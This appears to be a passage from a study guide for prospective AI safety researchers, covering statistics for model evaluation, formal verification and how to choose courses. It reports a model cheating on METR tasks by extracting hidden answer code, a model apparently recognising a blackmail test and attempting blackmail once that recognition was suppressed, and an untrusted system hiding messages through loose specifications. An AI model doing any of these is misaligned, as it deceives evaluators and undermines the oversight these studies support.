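Suppose a model goes through 300 trials without doing anything harmful. The formula above gives a standard error of zero, but 300 trials can't show that a failure is impossible. Instead, we can find the failure rates that would make this result unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1 percent, that is about 5 percent, so we can rule out rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. In general, the 95 percent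 upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

A model that is used a million times a day and fails 1 percent of the time would fail 10,000 times a day. Showing that a model's failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

Clustered trials and repeated testing weaken the result further. If the 300 trials were 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the wording never affected the result, the limit would rise to about 10 percent. If a developer keeps modifying and retesting a model, but every version still fails 1 percent of the time, there is about an even chance that at least one of the first 14 versions will pass all 300 trials.

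METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that finding which tasks a model completes 99 percent of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1 percent, because if 2 percent were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98 percent.

Testing alone therefore can't establish the very low failure rates needed when a failure could be catastrophic. Developers also need other safeguards, such as limits on what the system can do.

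### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people.

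METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, this is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. When it expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR 2026).

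METR then gives the model several attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. Fitting a curve that relates one quantity to another is called regression. Here the curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as t increases.

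Suppose a model completes a 30-minute task in 8 of 10 attempts and an 8-hour task in 2 of 10. The curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits both results exactly, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The model's horizon is therefore two hours, even though it never attempted a two-hour task. With 228 tasks, no curve fits every result, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

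### Why the intervals are wide

METR's January estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 117 to 480. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of results at random from the existing ones, choosing task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within them, then attempts, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the curve again to the new set, repeats the procedure many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the horizons.

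The width comes mainly from the choice of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Replacing a few tasks could therefore change the estimate considerably, while more attempts at the same tasks would reduce the width only a little. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on that suite and rose by 55 percent in January, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

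*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable. The measurement is too noisy to rank similar models, but overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison of their results on each task is more precise than comparing their separate intervals.

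The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon, because an error that doubles every model's horizon does not change the rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of tasks, and METR's new task suite shortened it from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023.

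### The March 2026 correction

Until March, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This matters most for strong models, because they succeed at most of the tasks, so METR has to extend the curve to find where it falls to 50 percent. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of two-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50 percent at 8 hours if the slope β is 1, but at about 11 hours if β is 0.8.

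METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. Aigazine had reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a corrected estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

METR also tried other reasonable choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to a 50 percent success rate at a shorter task length.

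The S-shape may be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI models as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### When the model cheats

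METR (2026) had a bigger problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon under three rules for scoring the cheating attempts.

| Rule for cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
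|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for something other than the skill being measured. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the results robust.

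Changing the scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while correcting the formula in March changed estimates by at most a fifth. A researcher who reads only the interval from 5 to 40 hours would not know that a different scoring rule gives an estimate far outside it.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check the results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes them a biased sample of real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter time horizons. METR acknowledges the difference between its tasks and real work, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable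 Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Another November report from METR shows how an interval can leave out important sources of uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that the range should be wider, from 1.3 to 3. It warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

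A model that recognises a test creates a more serious problem for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all 180 runs of the blackmail test described in the section on linear algebra, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1.7 percent on its blackmail rate. But after researchers removed the signs of test recognition from its activations, the model attempted blackmail in about 7 percent of runs. The altered model may not behave as the original would in real use, so 7 percent can't be taken as the true rate either. The 1.7 percent limit, however, applies only to situations like the test, which the model seemed to recognise as artificial. Running the same test 10,000 times would lower the limit but wouldn't make the sample more representative of real use.

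### Which parts of a statistics course to take

The essential topics are sampling, standard errors, confidence intervals, paired comparisons, linear and logistic regression, the bootstrap, and corrections for multiple comparisons. Students should also learn power analysis, which Miller used to calculate how many questions a test needs. They can look up most named significance tests as needed and leave proofs about very large samples for later.

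Many first courses leave out experimental design, the study of how to collect data so that a comparison answers the intended question. Anyone who plans to evaluate models should add it. For example, when METR changed its testing software in January, testing old models with the old software and new models with the new software would not have shown how much of any difference came from the models. METR therefore ran five models on the same tasks with both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

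A design course also covers control groups, random assignment, and blinding, which here means that graders don't know which model produced an answer. Students learn to set their rules, including what to do about cheating, before they see the results. A good exercise is to recalculate a published evaluation's confidence interval with the questions grouped into clusters, then list how the test differs from real use.

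Everyone who trains, tests or monitors models needs the full statistics course, but people who work only on agent foundations can manage with the statistics taught in a first probability course.

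## Programming languages and program verification: proving that code does what it should

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. A program that passes a long run of tests may still sometimes fail, while a correct proof rules out every failure that the specification covers. But the proof guarantees nothing beyond the specification, and writing one that captures what the program should do is much harder for an AI system that acts in the world than for a sorting routine.

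### A proof about a short function

This Python function divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. It returns the quotient q and the remainder r.

```
def divide(a, b):       # precondition: a ≥ 0 and b > 0
    q, r = 0, a
    while r >= b:       # invariant: a = q*b + r and r ≥ 0
        q, r = q + 1, r - b
    return q, r         # postcondition: a = q*b + r and 0 ≤ r < b
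```

A function's precondition is what the caller must ensure before the call, and its postcondition is what will then be true when the function returns. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. For example, a loop that divides 17 by 5 through repeated subtraction takes the quotient q and remainder r through (0, 17), (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), and the invariant 5q + r = 17 holds each time.

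1. At the start, q is 0 and r is a, so q × b + r = a. The precondition gives r ≥ 0.
2. Each pass replaces q × b + r with (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which is the same number. The loop runs only if r ≥ b, so r − b is not negative.
3. The loop ends only when r < b. Together with the invariant, that is the postcondition.
4. The loop does end, because each pass lowers r by at least 1 and r never goes below 0.

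Proving that a loop invariant holds takes induction over the passes of the loop. A computer can check each step easily, but finding the invariant can be hard. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as specified, so people often have to supply the invariant themselves.

If the programmer forgot to write "r < b" in the postcondition, a function that immediately returned quotient 0 and remainder a would meet the specification, and a verifier would correctly accept it. Soares makes the same point about verification in general, that it remains difficult to confirm that a specification describes the behaviour people intended.

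### Types as propositions, programs as proofs

A type describes a piece of data, such as "whole number" or "text". Many languages check types before a program runs and reject errors such as dividing a number by a word. Type theory, the mathematics of type systems, treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

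Here is a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line introduces two propositions, A and B, and a proof h of "A and B", and states the goal, which is a proof of "B and A". The second line splits h into its two parts and combines them in reverse order. If they were left in the original order, the result would have the wrong type and Lean would reject it.

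Type theory is useful because the same checker can handle both programs and proofs about them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proof checker can also be small, needing only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People who trust the checker and understand the statement being proved can therefore rely on a proof even if they can't follow it and don't trust its author.

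Lean has to restrict recursion in proofs because a function that called itself forever could have any type, including the type of proofs that 0 = 1.

### Helm's case for functional programming

Helm told students to learn a functional language such as Haskell or Scheme, because imperative languages such as C++ and Python rely on side effects. A function has a side effect if it changes something besides the value it returns. Suppose next() returns 1 on its first call and 2 on its second. Then next() + next() is 3, while 2 × next() is 2, so the usual rule that x + x = 2x fails. Without side effects, a function always gives the same output for the same input, and a checker can replace any expression with an equal one.

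One reader answered that the distinction between functional and imperative languages isn't real. In his view, a language's complexity, the quality of its type system and its odd corner cases matter more for proving things about programs. Another thought the two words describe programmers' cultures better than they describe languages. Helm agreed that the other factors matter but maintained that functional code is usually easier to check.

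Practice since then has mostly supported the readers. The best-known verified program, the operating system kernel seL4, is written in C, an imperative language. Rust is also largely imperative, but its type system rules out many memory errors that are common in C. Scheme, which Helm recommended, normally checks types only when the program runs.

Helm was right about side effects, though. Rust's type system works largely by controlling which parts of a program may change a given piece of data. The seL4 team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional language, and Lean is functional too. Helm also hoped the first self-modifying AI systems would use functional languages, but the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites Python code.

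### Bounding the output of a neural network

People can also prove things about a neural network, even though no programmer wrote its weights. Suppose a sensor reading x always lies between 1 and 2, and a tiny network computes

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂

The specification is that y stays below 3.

1. x + 1 lies between 2 and 3, so h₁ does too.
2. h₂ lies between 1 and 2.
3. y is at most 3 − 1 = 2 and at least 2 − 2 = 0.

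This proves the specification for infinitely many inputs at once. But the bounds are loose, because y is 1 for every permitted x. The upper bound combines the value of h₁ at x = 2 with the value of h₂ at x = 1, which can't occur together. This calculation therefore couldn't prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Treating the inputs from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2 separately bounds y between 0.5 and 1.5 in each case, which does prove it. But with 1,000 input variables, halving each variable's range would produce 2^1000 cases.

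Better methods keep track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on x, and so find that y is exactly 1. They have trouble with units whose input could be either positive or negative, because max(0, x) follows a different rule on each side of zero. Sixty such units can produce up to 2^60 combinations of positive and negative inputs. Leading tools, such as α,β-CROWN, split some of these cases and approximate the rest. They can verify image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to show that very small changes to an image's pixels won't change its label.

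Large language models have many layers, and any looseness in one layer's bounds carries over to the next. If every layer doubled the width of the bounds, 30 layers would make them about a billion times wider. The final bounds might show only that the probability of some word lies between 0 and 1, which is true of any model. The Iliad course teaches that worst-case bounds can become uninformative in this way even on simple models. A language model also lacks an obvious specification, since nobody can write "gives no harmful advice" as an inequality about its outputs.

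### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying an AI system's effects on the world, which may be possible even if nobody understands the system itself. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A program that controls a chemical plant's valves can illustrate them.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here, pressure rises by at most 3 bar a minute with the valve closed and falls by at least 1 bar a minute with it open.
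- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Here, pressure must stay below 100 bar.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

Suppose the program checks the pressure every minute, opens the valve at 90 bar or more and closes it otherwise. If the pressure starts below 90, it can never reach 93, because it can rise by at most 3 in a minute when it is below 90, and it falls when it is between 90 and 93. "The pressure is below 93" is therefore an invariant, like the one in the division function.

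Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide strong assurance that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better engineering theory cut the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. They rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary safety tests at 1 or 2 and a strong guarantee requiring at least 8.

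### Does the world model carry the difficulty?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies only to a model of the world. If residue blocks the plant's valve, the pressure will keep rising even if the proof is sound. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain software faults, but no proof covered the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software verification would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

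Biology is harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. The plant model, for example, only sets an upper limit of 3 bar a minute on how fast the pressure rises. For viruses, the reply proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology such proposals need is wildly beyond the state of the art.

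The reply also recommends monitoring the system while it runs. If the plant's pressure rises with the valve open, the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup can shut the plant down. The guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks, so one critic seems mistaken in thinking that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Monitoring helps only if there is still time to act.

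Small chances of error in a model also add up. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of error is one in a million each minute, this lower bound falls to 59 percent over a year.

I find the critics most convincing on the difficulty of modelling human behaviour. A model that allows people to do anything can't be wrong, but hardly any useful system is provably safe under it. A narrower model might be false, especially if an AI system is good at manipulating people. The reply concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for well-understood settings such as electricity grids.

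The largest attempt to build such systems has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop a general-purpose workflow for such systems, one of the programme's main parts. It instead expanded its work on mathematical tools, adding software and hardware verification, and now plans to apply them to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI, so it doesn't prove the critics right. Still, much of the world relevant to cybersecurity is code, which is far easier to model than people or cells.

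### Proofs written by AI systems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that many of the proofs have Lean versions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warns some results without Lean versions could contain errors. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

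If Lean accepts a proof without extra assumptions, a mathematician reviewing it only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, rather than check every step of the argument.

This success doesn't show that AI systems can verify large programs. An open problem in mathematics usually comes with a precise statement, while most software has no complete specification. Verifying software has also been very slow. seL4 has under 10,000 lines of C, and its original proof took about 200,000 lines. AI systems could make such proofs much easier to write, and they should help first where a specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating an old program from C into Rust. The old program supplies most of the specification, because the new one has to behave the same way.

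People should be careful about letting one AI system write both the program and the specification, since leaving out a condition such as "r < b" makes the proof easier. A loose specification also lets an untrusted system hide messages in its answers. Without "r < b", 17 divided by 5 has four acceptable answers, so the choice among them could carry two bits of information. The reply to the critics therefore suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the system could only give that answer or refuse.

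### Which courses to take

Someone who wants to work on safety guarantees should take a course in program verification that covers preconditions, invariants, automated solvers and model checking, which searches all the states a system can reach. A functional programming course is good preparation for Lean. Type theory can come later, when the student wants to know why Lean accepts some definitions and rejects others. The Fields Institute course spends one week on neural network verification, robustness certificates and the difference between statistical and worst-case guarantees. That is enough for most people who won't specialise in verifying neural networks.

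Soares lists type theory and program verification as optional tools, and that still seems right for most safety researchers. They can learn what a machine-checked proof does and doesn't establish by spending a few days proving small theorems in Lean.

Most research jobs require software skills more ordinary than program verification. An experimenter needs to write clear Python, use a deep learning library such as PyTorch, find bugs, use version control and run jobs on rented processors. The Iliad course spends a day on this material, including how to record experiments and manage datasets, but a beginner will need months of practice. Reproducing a published experiment from scratch is good practice because she can check her results against the published ones.

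## How to choose and order the courses, and what capable AI changes

A degree is too short to fit every course that could help with AI safety research, so students have to choose. Researchers disagree about whether students should study many subjects or master one, and about how soon they should start research. There is little evidence for any of these choices. AI systems can also now do much of the mathematics and programming that the courses teach, so students have to consider what they will still need to know.

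### Many subjects or one

In his *Study Guide*, Wentworth argues for breadth. A first course in a subject shows you what questions the subject can answer and what tools it has, so you know what to look up later, and each further course adds less. He also reasons that if one field's tools were enough for a problem like alignment, people would already understand the problem, so researchers have to bring in tools from elsewhere. He suggests keeping a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on one of them.

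In *Fixed Point Exercises*, Garrabrant (2018) also favours breadth and advises students to take the introductory class in every subfield. But Wentworth tells students to skip the first courses in real analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus), abstract algebra and topology, because intermediate courses usually review the useful parts.

A reader of the *Study Guide* made a good case for depth, arguing that some insights come only to people who take one small topic to an extreme. The reader's example was the theory of formal grammars. If a file format allows parts nested inside other parts, like brackets within brackets, the program that reads it needs a stack, a kind of memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Anyone who writes a malicious file therefore has indirect control of a stack inside that program. More complicated formats let a file behave almost like a program,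 so the theory gives a rough idea of how easy a format is to attack. Few students would see this after a week on grammars. The reader added that people who study only the basics may learn not to look at details.

Published research gives some support to both breadth and depth. Logical induction combines ideas from computability, logic, probability and topology, most of which a student meets in first courses. Singular learning theory depends on Hironaka's theorem in algebraic geometry, which an introductory course would not reach. Breadth seems better for finding a problem and depth for solving it, so a student can take first courses in several subjects until she has a problem she wants to work on, then go further in whatever subject it requires.

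Answering a question from Leong (2019) in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah drew a different distinction, between mathematical thinking and mathematical knowledge. He considers the thinking extremely useful and the knowledge mostly not, though he thinks knowledge matters more for MIRI's kind of research. Mathematical thinking includes being able to prove Pythagoras' theorem from first principles, rather than just knowing it, and working out without a formula that an extreme value affects an average more than a median. If Shah is right, students should prefer courses that make them solve unfamiliar problems, even if those courses cover less.

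### When to start research

Wentworth told a reader that learning most of his material took him five to six years, starting in high school. He doubted that anyone could save more than a year or two without much better study materials.

The best argument for spending that long is that foundational knowledge stays useful longer than knowledge of particular tools. Löb's 1955 proof is still correct, while researchers already doubt how useful sparse autoencoders are. Students also can't easily notice gaps in their own knowledge. Someone who has never studied clustered data may calculate a confidence interval that is far too narrow, and her software won't warn her.

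Richard Ngo gives different advice in his introduction to Alignment 201, a nine-week curriculum on current alignment research. Its prerequisites are courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, plus an introduction to alignment, but Ngo thinks most people should get significantly more machine learning experience before reading all of it, and that their own engineering or research projects should usually come first. A project shows a student which mathematics she lacks. It also shows her whether she likes the work before she spends years preparing for it.

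Wentworth's and Ngo's positions are closer than they look. Wentworth writes in the *Study Guide* that he studied most of his subjects because they were relevant to a problem that interested him, and practised them on such problems. He also tells readers they don't need to study everything on the list. Ngo's prerequisites would still take most beginners many months.

How soon a student can start a project depends on the field. A student who knows dot products and a little Python can build a probe, but agent theory takes longer. In the comments on *Fixed Point Exercises*, someone asked how long a decent programmer with basic algebra and statistics would need to understand a technical MIRI paper, studying two hours a day. One reader replied that they had been in a similar position that January and could make their way through logical induction by the end of the year. At that pace, this would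 be roughly 600 to 700 hours. This is one person's report, and people who gave up were less likely to answer.

### University or self-study

A university gives students deadlines, marked work and teachers who notice their mistakes. It can also provide a supervisor who knows which problems are worth attempting. Self-study lets students skip material they don't need and use the best lectures from anywhere.

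Wentworth took a degree, but he also worked through textbooks and online lectures and sat in on half a dozen courses at universities where he was not enrolled. When a reader of the *Study Guide* suggested that people could study twice as fast outside college, he found this plausible but did not expect it to work for most people. Another reader argued that a good mentor makes reading lists more or less obsolete. That may be true, but beginners can find a reading list much more easily than they can find a mentor.

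Some courses admit people without a relevant degree. Gergely and Kōshin, in *Announcement*, offered a learning theory course of four hours a week for six weeks to anyone with the proficiency of a mathematics major. One applicant to Iliad had taken calculus and probability courses and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An Iliad organiser told them this would probably have been enough for the April course, but warned that the standard could rise. Iliad's research fellowship is harder to enter, and most successful applicants need either substantial experience of mathematical research or a strong performance in the Intensive.

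Self-study can therefore get someone into a course, but she will usually need evidence of research ability to go further. A university student can get much of what she needs by choosing her optional courses well. Someone with a degree in another field should try a few months of study and a small project before paying for a second degree.

### What happened to RAISE

RAISE, the project behind the 20-level curriculum in logic, set theory and computability, ran a trial in April 2019 to measure whether its teaching worked. The trial did not give a positive result, but it had few participants, their results varied widely, and the team had not tested their knowledge beforehand. It therefore provides almost no evidence for or against the course.

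Leong attributes RAISE's closure to the trial. The founder's account, *RAISE post-mortem*, puts more weight on money and on doubts about the project's value. RAISE spent about two years building its platform and never had more than two months of funding. More than 80 people volunteered to create material, but most did not show up consistently, so RAISE gradually began paying people instead. Then a major safety research organisation declined to continue funding RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the field, rejected an application. The founder was tired and out of money. An insider had also told the team that the field needed better research more than additional researchers.

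The critics who answered Leong mostly doubted the team or the kind of researcher it hoped to produce. Habryka thought the team lacked research experience and the technical background it was trying to teach, and so chose obvious topics over useful ones. Peter McCluskey expected the most valuable work to come from people who ask new questions, a skill that is hard to teach. Neither objection shows that logic and computability are the wrong subjects, but Habryka's suggests asking whether the person who wrote a study list has used the material in research.

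In November 2021 the founder of RAISE added a note comparing it with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a newer course from Cambridge that seemed likely to succeed. The founder concluded that the main difference was that the Cambridge organisers used existing materials instead of writing their own. Students can also save time by using existing materials, since good textbooks exist for most of these subjects.

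### What participants and programmes report

The Iliad Intensive was better received, according to its organisers' summary of the April feedback, but the evidence is still weak. The cohort had 16 people, chosen from 40 applicants mainly for their mathematical ability, and Iliad selected the testimonials it published. Nobody compared the participants with similar people who studied alone, and enjoying a course doesn't show that someone will do better research afterwards.

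Entry criteria show what the people who run training programmes think matters. Iliad says in *Announcing* that it will select participants for one of its autumn 2026 programmes by "estimated mathematical strength". For the Intensive, it looks for technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. MATS, by contrast, welcomes people from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages, and its autumn 2026 fellowship added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

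There is even less evidence from employers. Signpost News' *Applications Open for Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that the AI developer Anthropic encourages applicants from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and engineering. This is a second-hand notice about a fellowship and does not describe how the company chooses staff. Announcements also tend to describe the applicants a programme hopes to attract, who may differ from the people it accepts. Together, they suggest that general quantitative ability matters more than any particular list of courses.

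### Six disputed subjects

**Category theory** is the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them. Helm recommended it, and one MIRI researcher favors it on the grounds that explaining a mind in terms of simpler parts requires looking at the same thing on several levels. Its one clear use in agent foundations is in a problem that works backwards from the conclusion of Lawvere's theorem, that functions have fixed points. Continuous functions from probabilities to probabilities do have them, and the problem is to find a collection of agents that could represent every continuous way of responding to one another. An article in *Fixed Points*, the series that begins with Garrabrant's exercises, proposes reflective oracles as a solution. The course is worth taking for people who want to work on this problem. Others can learn Lawvere's theorem from Yanofsky's version instead.

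**Topology** is the study of continuity and the properties of a shape that survive stretching. Agent theorists need it for the fixed point theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani, but most other researchers can skip it. A month is enough to learn the two theorems and why their conditions are necessary. For example, halving every number from 0 to 1 leaves only 0 fixed, so if you remove 0 from the set, no fixed point remains. Rotating a circle by a quarter turn also leaves no point fixed, because a circle, unlike a disc, has a hole in the middle.

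**Quantum computing** matters to safety researchers mainly because a large quantum computer would break any guarantee that depends on factoring being hard, but a researcher can know this without taking the course. The impossibility results from computability theory still apply to quantum computers, because they can't solve the halting problem either. The *Study Guide* lists quantum physics among the subjects that are useful in general but less so for alignment. A student short on time can skip both quantum computing and quantum physics.

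**Parallel computing** is in the same part of Wentworth's guide. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of processors at once, and splitting up the work is difficult. If 5 percent of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Most safety experiments are easier to divide. For example, Lu and colleagues needed 330,000 answers from each model for their study of the Assistant Axis, and processors can produce those answers independently. Existing software handles this well, so only people who plan to build training systems need a full course.

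**Numerical analysis** deserves more attention than it usually gets. It studies calculations that use limited precision or a finite number of steps, and how they go wrong. Wentworth recommends it partly because he considers ideas such as the condition number general principles for modelling the world. Suppose gradient descent is minimising the loss 50a² + ½b², so the slopes are 100a and b. A step size above 0.02 makes a grow without limit. A step size of 0.01 sends a to zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1 percent per step and needs about 230 steps to lose 90 percent of its size. The ratio of the two curvatures, here 100, is the condition number, which measures how difficult the problem is. Ji and colleagues found a related problem, a sampling fault in estimates of the learning coefficient. A few weeks on numerical methods would help anyone who uses such estimates.

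Readers of the introduction to Alignment 201 disagreed about **cognitive science**. One asked why alignment courses ignore decades of research on human values. Ngo replied that most people in the field expect the hardest part to be getting an AI system to reliably pursue any chosen goal, and that advanced systems will understand human values well anyway. The reader answered that developers couldn't test that understanding unless they had a good account of human values themselves.

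Oversight depends on how people judge answers, whoever is right about values. Iliad covers how real people depart from the assumptions behind reward models, and Carro and colleagues' experiment on debate used methods from psychology. Students who want to work on reward models, debate or persuasion should take a course on human judgement. The course is optional for those who want to work on interpretability or agent theory.

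### Does study still pay when AI can do the work?

In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 percent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

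This strengthens the case for studying less. A student can now ask an AI system for a derivation when she needs it, explained at her level, instead of preparing years in advance. If she needs a formal proof, Lean can do most of the checking. On this view, she only needs to know which subject a problem belongs to, and software can do the rest.

But somebody still has to state the problem correctly, which is hard even in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Those problems had definite answers, and most questions in safety research are much harder to state precisely.

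Checking research can require as much knowledge as doing it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. It took people who knew the questions well to see that the results weren't good enough. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models may do better.

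Some errors are invisible to a reader who lacks a particular idea. For example, Melo and colleagues wrongly claim that halting makes a system's other properties decidable. A reader who had never seen a reduction would have little reason to look for the counterexample. An AI system might find the mistake if asked, but it might also agree with the paper, and the reader would have no way to tell which answer was right.

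Students should therefore spend less time on becoming fast at routine techniques, such as difficult integrals or row reduction, and more on definitions, assumptions and counterexamples. They still need to do exercises, because people learn what a definition rules out by using it. A student who lets an AI system do her exercises misses this practice, so she would do better to attempt each problem first and then ask the system to find her mistakes. She can also remove an assumption from a theorem and work out which step of the proof fails.

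Ngo's advice to do projects early needs a similar change. A project that is mostly engineering now teaches less about research, because an AI agent can do most of it. A better project requires the student to decide what to measure, what to compare it with, and what result would change her mind.

### Short timelines

Many people in the field expect AI systems to take over most research within a few years. Iliad (2026) cites short timelines as a reason for launching three extra fellowship cohorts before the end of the year. *Learning Math in Time for Alignment* (NicholasKross, 2024) describes five years as almost reasonable for learning one or two subfields deeply, but challenges readers to learn enough mathematics in one or two years.

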